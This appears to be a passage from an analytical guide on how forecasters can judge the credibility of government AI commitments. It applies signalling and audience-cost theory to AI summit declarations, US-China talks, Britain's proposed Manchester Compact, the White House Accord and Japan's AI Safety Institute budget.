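In Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos," to convince him that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. Trager uses a model to explain why admitting that one issue matters less can make a government more believable about another.

In Trager's worked example, a government makes demands on a rival over two issues. For each issue, there is a 60% chance that the government considers it important enough to fight over. Peace on its own terms is worth 50 to the government and war is worth 20. Losing an important issue lowers the government's payoff by 35, and losing an unimportant one lowers it by 5.

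Suppose the government cares only about the first issue. If it says so, the rival concedes that issue and keeps the other, which is worth 45 to the government. If it claims that both are important, the rival concedes both 64% of the time, which is worth 50. Otherwise the rival refuses everything and the government goes to war, which is worth 20. Claiming both is therefore worth about 39 on average, so the government does better by telling the truth.

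A government that cares about neither issue will claim to care about both, since it can back down if the rival refuses. The claim is still informative, even though making it carries no penalty. After hearing it, the rival puts the chance that the government would fight unless it got its way on both issues at 69%, up from 36%, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. In the same model with only one issue in dispute, nothing the government said would make the rival more likely to back down.

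Trager points out that the government's last move could also be to accept an agreement or walk away, which makes the model relevant to treaties. By this logic, Burnham would have told other governments more about his four guardrails if he had said which ones he could do without.

Leaders may have good reason to avoid such admissions. Trager cites political scientist James Morrow's argument that trying to link issues can signal weakness as well as willingness to compromise. Governments also mostly make these admissions in private, as Kennedy did, so forecasters cannot hear them.

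### Four summit declarations

The declarations from the four AI summits are close to pure cheap talk. None is legally binding, and none assigns anyone to check what the signatories do.

| Summit | Who signed | What they promised | What was dated or checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | To identify shared risks from advanced AI and support research on them | Another meeting in 2024 |
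| **Seoul, May 2024** | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement. China signed neither | To cooperate on AI safety and work out when a risk counts as severe | Proposals on severe risks in time for the Paris summit |
| **Paris, February 2025** | About 60 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | Very little |
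| **New Delhi, February 2026** | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | To support voluntary projects that spread the benefits of AI | Very little |

At Bletchley, China and the United States both signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their agreement on the danger was notable, but the signatories took on almost no obligations. They did keep their promise to meet again in 2024. The summit also led to a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which appeared in interim form before the Seoul summit and in full before the Paris one. A government that never intended to accept limits could have supported both the follow-up meeting and the report.

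In Seoul, companies made the promise that was easiest to check. Sixteen AI developers agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. By March 2025, twenty companies had signed up, and the independent evaluator METR counted twelve that had published a framework. Observers could tell which companies had kept the promise, although a published framework may still be weak. The ministers planned for proposals on the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe, but the statement that governments signed in Paris contained no thresholds.

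The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the subject moved from catastrophic risk towards access and economic development. One would expect this if governments with very different interests have to agree on every sentence. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that any of them would support a particular restriction.

### The refusals in Paris

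The refusal of the United States and Britain to sign the statement was the most informative act at the Paris summit. The statement would not have bound them to anything, and refusing meant embarrassing their French hosts. A government with no strong feelings about the text would have signed it, just as both countries had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul.

The American reason for refusing was fairly clear. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks, so the refusal was early evidence of how it would treat international rules, and it proved a good guide. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026, Trump was still rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

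Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing. A government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. By that account, the text was too weak. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington, though the government denied this. A few days later, it renamed AISI, replacing "safety" with "security", which fits either explanation.

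The two refusals should therefore have affected a forecast differently. The American refusal made a substantive agreement less likely, because that government objected to regulation itself. The British refusal showed that something had changed since Bletchley, but to know what, an observer had to rely on the government's explanation, which was cheap talk.

A year later, both countries signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The administration said this in the same week that it signed, so it was not using its signature to show interest in a substantive agreement.

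### Trump and Xi in the autumn of 2026

Talks between Washington and Beijing matter more to a forecast than any of these declarations. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Two more meetings followed, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

The September meeting followed preparatory diplomacy by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was willing to discuss risks it shared with China. The following week, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Roytburg, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, and China's commerce ministry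 called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

Trump hinted at little of this in public that week. On 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that AI must always develop under human control. Anyone who relied on Trump's post would have misjudged the American negotiating position and probably the Chinese one too.

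The two governments then announced the incident channel and the dialogue. Their announcements contained one dated promise, and the two versions of it differed slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, in which the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". ABC News reported that the Chinese statement was a single page and gave few details. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what information each side would have to give the other.

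On 10 November, Bessent described part of the agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later, the talks were still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

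It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no session of the dialogue. Bessent listed the trip's achievements the next day, and AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention one either. China had publicised the September talks within days, so the silence is mild evidence that officials held no separate session. Unless one of the governments reports a meeting, the deadline is best treated as unconfirmed and probably missed.

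The Shenzhen meeting produced two new statements, both from the American side. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought there should be at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

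Describing this second agreement, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation". A rule for any decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a rule for launching major operations might permit AI to choose thousands of targets once a human had approved the campaign. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

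The Chinese account contains neither statement. Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Beijing may have preferred its own wording, but an agreement that only one side describes is weaker evidence than the incident channel, which both governments announced in nearly identical sentences. If Beijing later ignored the "minimum guardrails", it could truthfully say it had never announced any.

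Washington also took costlier action that week. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That is possible, since rivals can compete over chips and still share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. But the restrictions suggest that US and Chinese interests are far apart on the speed of AI development, and Crawford and Sobel's model implies that talk on that subject will stay vague.

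### Specific promises and surprising ones

The two governments' September promise of an exchange in November was more modest than Trump's November remarks about guardrails, but it was more useful to a forecaster because by December anyone could check whether the exchange had taken place. A government that names a date lets others see if it breaks its promise, as Sartori's theory requires. The government also has to settle some practical questions first, so a detailed promise suggests that officials have done some work. When the deadline arrives, the forecaster gets a second piece of evidence.

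The incident channel partly reveals the governments' intentions, but they would reveal much more by announcing which office would answer a call, how quickly it would have to respond and what kinds of accident it had to report. They could do so when Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A statement also deserves more weight if it goes against what the speaker would normally want to say. Xi's call for human control of AI does not deserve that extra weight, because it was conventional and suits Beijing. Roytburg observed that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words the day before Xi's White House appearance. The call makes China look responsible while Xi asks Washington to loosen its chip controls, and it helps China lead the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries. A Chinese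 government that would never accept inspections would have the same reasons to make the same call.

Trump's comments are more interesting because they changed. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Ten days later, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning that the Justice Department and existing law were enough. In early November, Reuters reported him saying he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. By 19 November, he was presenting minimum guardrails as something he and Xi both wanted.

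Trump's comment is better evidence than Xi's, even though Xi's sounds more committed to safety. Trump had just spent two months telling supporters and technology companies that new rules were unnecessary, and softening that position risked annoying them. If he were firmly opposed to any agreement, he could easily have kept saying so.

It is hard to say how much better. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. The two comments are compatible if "minimum" means very little. He was also a guest in China and hoping for larger purchases of American farm goods, so agreeing with his host may have been in his interest that week. And a change of tone is weaker evidence from a politician who often changes tone than from one who rarely does. The shift makes further talks more likely, but it provides little evidence about whether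 Trump would accept binding limits on American companies.

A forecaster can check a surprising statement by seeing whether the speaker repeats it to an audience that will dislike it. If Trump defended minimum guardrails to American technology executives, it would be harder to dismiss his support for them as a guest's politeness.

### How often governments keep summit promises

Governments have made thousands of promises at G7 and G20 summits, and the G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto have tracked compliance for decades. Each year, the groups choose a set of priority commitments and check what each member does about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The groups average the scores and convert them to percentages, so −1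 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

On this scale, compliance has averaged about 71% for the G20 and about three-quarters for the G7. A group can score 70% even if only half its members fully keep a promise. For example, if five out of ten countries fully keep it, four keep part of it and one does nothing, their average score is 0.4, which converts to 70%. If every country started but none finished, the group would still score 50%.

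A stricter method gives a much lower number. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined economic promises from the G7 summits of 1975 to 1989, judging many of them by results such as growth and inflation. The average score was about 0.31, where 1 meant complete fulfilment. This method may be too harsh, because governments do not fully control growth or inflation, but the Toronto method gives credit for passing a law or starting a programme even if it achieves nothing.

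Neither figure shows how much difference the promises made, because governments often promise what they already intend to do. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance with treaties is often high because they require little that governments would not have done anyway. Agreements that require bigger changes give governments more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

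The Toronto averages are a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether G20 members will act on an ordinary summit promise about AI, such as funding a training scheme. They would be far too high for a promise to let foreign inspectors into data centres, which would be much harder for governments to keep. They also don't measure how likely governments are to make such a promise. Compliance with the principles that G20 ministers endorsed in Chapel Hill in September will probably be high, because most of the governments that endorsed them already wanted more innovation and investment.

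## Public commitments and laws that make retreat costly

A government that promised to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would have to persuade others that breaking the promise would hurt it. Its leader can do this by tying their own hands with public commitments or laws, but how much a breach would hurt depends on how other people respond.

### From promise to punishment

The commitment has to be public and clear enough for people to recognise a breach, and somebody has to notice the breach. Voters, legislators, courts or other governments then have to punish the leader for it. The leader has to expect this punishment, because otherwise it can't influence the decision. If the leader wants to reassure a rival, the rival has to understand all of this too.

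A public commitment may not stop a government from backing out. A government that promises to "work towards" inspections can keep its word by holding a meeting, without ever allowing an inspection. If it promises not to train a certain kind of model and then trains one in a data centre that no outsider can enter, the breach may go undetected. Voters may notice a breach and not mind, either because they never wanted the policy or because the leader has a good excuse. A leader who is about to retire may not care what voters think.

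In the earlier numerical example, an insincere government gained 4 from being believed and faced a penalty of 8 for backing out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone notices the breach, but only a one-in-three chance that anyone then punishes it. The expected penalty falls to 2.4, so the government will make the promise and break it. Perfect monitoring would raise the expected penalty only to about 2.7. Doubling the chance of punishment would raise it to 4.8, enough to deter the government. Better inspection technology therefore does little for an AI agreement if nobody is willing to act on what the inspectors find.

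### Whether voters punish a broken commitment

Most research on this question concerns voters and military threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which either of two leaders can go to war, retreat or keep raising the stakes at any point. Retreating brings an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Eventually one leader would prefer fighting to retreating, and the other can see this and give way.

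In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Known military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis begins, because both leaders took it into account before they started. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. If that holds for AI, an American promise to accept inspections should be more believable than a Chinese one. But the model assumes that audiences punish retreat, and that assumption still had to be tested.

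Historical cases are a poor test of whether the public punishes leaders for backing down, because leaders who expect punishment will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used invented crises instead. In 2004, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to send troops to push the invaders back but had done nothing when the invasion continued. The United States did not intervene in either story, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Tomz also randomly varied other details, such as whether the invader was a dictatorship and whether its victory would harm the United States.

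Of the people who read that the president had simply stayed out, 33% disapproved, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat. The penalty was larger if the president had gone further before retreating, for example by using some force. When Tomz asked why, people tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

The finding has held up outside the United States. In early 2023, researchers repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies, including Brazil, Germany, India and Japan. Empty threats reduced approval in all seven, although the average effect was about half as large as in the original experiment.

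It is less clear how much of this penalty would apply to a promise about AI. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people disapprove of a president for making a threat at all, even if the president carries it out. Experiments like Tomz's may therefore overstate how much people dislike inconsistency. A promise to accept inspections threatens nobody, so a leader who broke it would face only the penalty for inconsistency.

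An AI agreement would also consist largely of promises to hold back, whereas Tomz studied a threat to act. Jack Levy and colleagues tested both kinds of commitment experimentally in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015). They argued that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. They found that it does, but less severely than it punishes an abandoned threat, partly because people responded differently to new information in the two cases. A president who promised not to build a certain kind of AI, then built it after reports that China was doing so, might lose some support at home but probably not much.

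### Why leaders leave themselves a way out

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, suspected that Tomz's format, which put a leader's threat and retreat in one paragraph, made the inconsistency more obvious than news coverage usually would. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any.

One reason was that leaders seldom made commitments clear enough to break. They warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or what would trigger them. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case in which a leader used a threat to create a new commitment. Leaders who issued a clear ultimatum had almost always already decided to fight.

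The other main reason was that the public cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Where leaders seemed to have tied their hands, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start. For instance, when Britain and France confronted each other in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising diplomatic letters, which seemed to leave him no room to retreat. But the public and much of his cabinet were already furious with France and would have punished a retreat even if he had published nothing.

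Forecasters can therefore look at public opinion as well as the promise itself. A leader who promises strict rules for AI will find it hard to retreat if voters already want them, but the promise adds little if they don't. The opposition's view matters for the same reason. Snyder and Borghard discuss work by Kenneth Schultz, who found that democratic leaders are reluctant to make irrevocable threats unless the opposition agrees with the policy. Opposition support for an AI agreement would also make it more likely to survive a change of government.

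Reiter (2025) takes the case against hand-tying further in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. He argues that states and leaders almost never tie their hands when they make commitments to go to war, because they fear being dragged into the wrong one. They would rather sink costs, which leaves them free to stay out. Fearon's 1997 model predicted the opposite preference. According to Reiter, every alliance since 1945 includes flexible language that lets its members decide for themselves whether they have to fight.

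He does not extend the claim to other subjects. In his account, a government weighs the value of being believed against the value of staying flexible, and war is a special case because the wrong war can do so much harm. AI may be closer to war than to most subjects of diplomacy. A government that believed its rival was secretly building a decisive weapon would want to leave an inspection treaty quickly. So forecasters should expect even a serious AI treaty to include an exit clause, and shouldn't treat the clause as a sign of bad faith. Agreeing to a treaty without one would be an unusually strong signal.

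### What joining an institution reveals

Treaties and international organisations can add penalties that voters would not impose. Other members may retaliate against a state that cheats, exclude it from the benefits of membership or trust it less on other matters. Martin's model applies the distinction between commitment and signalling to the decision to join, treating these penalties as the commitment and the burdens of joining as the signal.

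In the model, a government decides whether to join an institution, and a partner then decides whether to cooperate with the government. If the partner cooperates, the government can keep its word or cheat. In an example with invented numbers, keeping its word is worth 6 to a reliable government and 2 to an unreliable one. Cheating is worth 10 to either, so without an institution both would cheat.

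Now suppose the institution is free to join and imposes a penalty of 5 on cheats. Cheating is then worth only 5, so the reliable government keeps its word, but the unreliable one still cheats. Both join because joining is free, so the partner learns nothing from seeing a government join. If the partner would gain 4 from cooperating with a reliable government and lose 6 with an unreliable one, it should cooperate only if it already believes the government is more than 60% likely to be reliable.

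An entry cost of 5.5 would solve this problem. The reliable government would pay it to gain 6, but the unreliable one would not pay it to gain 5. If the cost were 7, even the reliable government would stay out, and if it were 1, both might join. Martin's model therefore predicts that institutions that are free to join will have many members, and that those members will often break their commitments.

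Martin compares this with the history of world trade rules. Former colonies could join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with almost no bargaining. Since 1995, its successor, the World Trade Organization, has put applicants through long negotiations and made many of them rewrite their laws. Entry had started to get harder before then. Mexico agreed terms of entry in 1979 but decided not to join, and when it came back in 1985, existing members demanded much more. An AI body could similarly require applicants to open one large data centre to inspectors before joining, which would tell it more about them than a signature alone.

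Martin also describes Jana von Stein's research on an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions. Countries that accepted the rule tended to comply, but von Stein concluded that this was because those that would have struggled to comply had stayed out, and that the commitment itself had little effect. Acceptance is still useful to forecasters because it indicated which countries would comply.

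Even when institutions impose penalties, these are rarely strong enough to deter everyone. Martin cites a finding by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds that about a quarter of states broke their alliance commitments when war came. But Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945 once he allows for the treaties' flexible language. The findings differ partly because Leeds's data end in 1944. Reiter's result also shows that a treaty can go unviolated because it leaves its members free to do as they like. A forecaster should therefore read the exceptions in an AI treaty before giving weight to governments' compliance with it.

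### How hard each legal step is to undo

Governments can put the same policy into several legal forms, and some are much harder to reverse than others. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to reverse, but the order is approximate because countries have different constitutions.

| Step | What it takes to reverse it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| **Political statement** | Saying something different | Voters, the press and other governments |
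| **Executive order** | A new order from the same president or the next one | The same people, and anyone who has come to rely on the order |
| **Signing a treaty** | Announcing that the country will not ratify it | Other signatories |
| **Ratifying a treaty** | Giving formal notice, then usually waiting several months or more | Other parties, and sometimes the legislature |
| **Statute** | Passing another law | Any group able to block a bill |

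Signing a treaty usually does not bind a country to carry it out. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and only until it makes clear that it will not ratify. At the end of 2000, the United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In May 2002, a new administration sent a letter saying it did not intend to become a party.

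How hard a step is to take can matter as much as how hard it is to undo. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again. American ratification is therefore strong evidence that politicians widely support a treaty, but a weaker commitment to stay in it. A British government can ratify a treaty after putting it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, unless either house objects, so British ratification is weaker evidence of wide support.

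A statute is usually the hardest step to reverse because opponents need a majority to repeal it. A bill to put CAISSI, the American testing centre, into law would therefore protect it better than another announcement. But a statute is not a promise to other countries, and it may require little. In the release about Burnham's call for guardrails, for example, the Prime Minister's Office also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. If the amendment passes, ministers will have to consider the question, but they could still exempt those services.

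A country can sign a treaty long before ratifying it, as the first binding international treaty on AI shows. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Nine countries signed that day, including the United States, Britain and Israel, as did the European Union. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and several others signed over the following year. But a year after the convention opened, nobody had ratified it. It takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, so it did not yet bind anyone in the autumn of 2025. The Council's Treaty Office publishes an up-to-date list of ratifications, which is useful for checking the convention's status before citing it as evidence.

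A year's delay is weak evidence of bad faith, because ratification is often slow. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime in 2001 and ratified it in 2011. But a change of government during the delay can put the commitment at risk. The Biden administration signed the AI convention less than five months before Trump took office, and the Trump administration has opposed international AI rules since.

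Investors seem to understand the difference between signing and ratifying. Martin cites Yoram Haftel's study of treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Foreign investment rose only after both countries had ratified the treaty.

Even with enough ratifications, the AI convention would not be a substantive agreement. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts activities that protect national security, leaves each party some choice over how to deal with private companies, and gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre. Ratifying it would show that a government is willing to bind itself on AI in general, but would be little evidence of whether it would accept limits on the most advanced systems.

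### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's plan for an AI agreement is still a political statement, though he has repeated it. On 22 September he said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also warned about unconstrained AI in his UN speech (Lawless, 2026, *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*). On 30 November he named the agreement the "Manchester Compact" before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham was mayor there until this year, so a failure would embarrass him more than it would most prime ministers.

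The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for the agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

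Governments could turn the guardrails on incidents and independent checks into obligations that others could catch them breaking, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove they had broken the promise that AI will be a force for good.

The pledge is difficult to break. Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, which the host largely controls, and to pursue the Compact "with the aim of agreeing" it. The G20 works by consensus, so other members could reject the Compact without Burnham breaking his word. He would clearly break the pledge only if he stopped trying, and a government can appear to be trying for a long time.

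If Burnham retreated, he could also blame any of several obstacles, perhaps truthfully. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos that draws on Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Barker (2026) also warned in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, the timeline "could shift dramatically".

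It is not obvious who would punish him. The Liaison Committee can question him again, and newspapers would readily cover a failed summit in his own city. British voters seem to favour rules. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But voters who want rules at home may not care whether the G20 agrees to a compact, and the governments most opposed to international rules would be relieved if the plan failed.

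Burnham did make one promise that people can check almost immediately. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 December. If nothing appears, he will have missed a deadline he set himself two weeks earlier. But the details are only "for discussion", so almost any paper would keep the promise. The paper's contents will be more informative than its timing. Observers should look for requirements that a developer or government could fail to meet, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents.

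The new cabinet committee on AI is harder to judge from outside. A prime minister can create or abolish such a committee without a vote, and its discussions are confidential, so the public would struggle to tell if it stopped meeting. But it takes up some of Burnham's time, and chairing it himself will make it harder for him to blame a junior minister if the policy fails.

Burnham's pledge commits him to some extent, but mainly to producing a document with the right name. A host who needs a text by a fixed date has reason to accept weak terms. The pledge should therefore raise the estimated probability that leaders will announce something called the Manchester Compact much more than the probability that they will reach a substantive agreement.

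The prime minister could change that by introducing a bill that required developers in Britain to accept independent checks whatever the G20 decided. Opponents and allies would then have something specific to hold him to. He would also lose support among companies that dislike the bill, which a prime minister who wanted only a successful summit would prefer to avoid.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

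Trump issued an executive order the same day. An order is in principle a stronger legal step than a voluntary accord, but the safety promises were in the accord. The order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The commitments would have been hard to break at first because the September text had no dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), and its officials met the six companies on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They agreed on deadlines for four central goals of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord".

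By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards.

The dates are an improvement because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that has not hired one will have broken its promise. But a company could hire a friendly firm, show it very little and still meet the deadline. The companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may be able to comply before anyone has settled what good controls are. Observers will learn more from each contract's terms than from its existence, especially whether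 the auditor can test unreleased models and publish its findings, and who can dismiss it.

Faisal points out that the accord includes no penalties for missing a date. The White House could shame a company that missed one or make it harder for that company to win federal contracts. But when the accord was announced, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An administration that presents the accord as proof that cooperation works would have some reason to overlook a missed date.

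Regulators or shareholders might punish a company for breaking a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception, and it could in principle do the same with a broken promise about safety audits. State attorneys general have similar powers. Shareholders of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia could sue if the companies misled them. But all of these actions require a clear false statement, so a company can protect itself by promising little, in vague terms.

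Hiring an auditor costs these companies very little compared with their revenues, so most or all of them will probably meet the December deadline. Meeting it would be weak evidence of how they would behave if an audit threatened to delay a product. Observers could learn more from a missed deadline. If the White House responded by publicly rebuking the company or taking away a contract, the other five would have reason to take the January deadlines seriously. If it did nothing, they would learn that they could ignore those deadlines too.

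The accord would not be an international agreement even with perfect compliance, and it does not commit the American government to one. It might help prepare for one, because auditors who learn to check American models could later help verify a treaty. Or it might serve as a substitute, by letting the administration argue that American companies already accept independent checks and need no international rules. For now, it is more likely to be a substitute, given the vice president's remarks and Washington's campaign against new G20 oversight bodies.

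The overlap with Burnham's guardrails could still make a compact easier to agree on. Britain wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and the six companies have just promised to hire some. The United States could sign a Manchester Compact that welcomed such audits without asking its companies to do anything new. It would give up more if it let a foreign body such as AISI see the auditors' findings. An administration that wanted only to avoid regulation would have little reason to offer that access.

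## How to read budgets and staffing

Burnham's pledge and the White House accord will cost little until somebody pays to carry them out. Budgets and staff numbers are therefore a useful check on what leaders say. But a headline about £100 million may refer to money a government has spent, might spend over the next five years, or had already announced last year.

### From announcement to spending

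Public money usually passes through five steps, although the details differ between countries.

| Step | What the government has paid | What it can still reverse | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announcement** | Nothing | Everything, at the price of some embarrassment | Weakly tied hands |
| **Budget request** | Nothing, though a ministry may have dropped another request to make room | Everything, and the finance ministry or legislature may cut it anyway | Weakly tied hands |
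| **Appropriation** (the legislature makes the money legally available) | Nothing | Ministers may delay or redirect the money, and the legislature can cancel it | Tied hands, because a reversal usually needs a vote or a public fight |
| **Contract or hire** | Deposits and the first salaries | The remaining payments, less any cancellation fees or redundancy pay | Installment cost |
| **Spending** | The full sum | Only what it can resell or reuse | Sunk cost, or a reducible cost if carrying out an agreement would recover the money |

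Even an appropriation does not guarantee spending. In 2025, the Trump administration withheld about $4 billion of foreign aid that Congress had appropriated, and the Supreme Court let it do so while a legal challenge continued.

Japan's attempt to expand its AI Safety Institute shows how far a staffing plan can fall short of an announced target. On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like Britain's. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office, has a roadmap that reaches only 60 people within a year and 100 within three. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion for the expansion (about $59 million at the draft plan's exchange rate), compared with ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget.

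The institute could not use the new money straight away. According to Japan's Cabinet Office's January 2026 slides, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, the Cabinet Office would transfer the money to the industry ministry on 30 January, and the ministry would then pass it to the agency that houses the institute. In December the cabinet had adopted a plan to double the institute's staff immediately, but the institute still had about 30 people in March, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Three months is too short to prove bad faith, but anyone who had treated the figure of 200 as a fact in December would have overestimated the institute's size more than sixfold.

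The government's regular budget request for the fiscal year starting in April 2026 included ¥680 million for the institute and its partners to make AI agents more secure (Japan's Cabinet Office, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*). The Cabinet Office's later summary of the final budget, also titled *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, does not list this among the main items. The most likely explanation is that the supplementary budget had covered the work by then. Someone who checked only the regular budget might have concluded that the government had lost interest.

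The kind of signal also depends on where the money comes from. The ¥8.8 billion becomes a sunk cost as the institute spends it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for a second year. Regular funding would create an installment cost. In April, officials were still looking for a stable source of money, and one option required a change in the law.

### Comparing sums fairly

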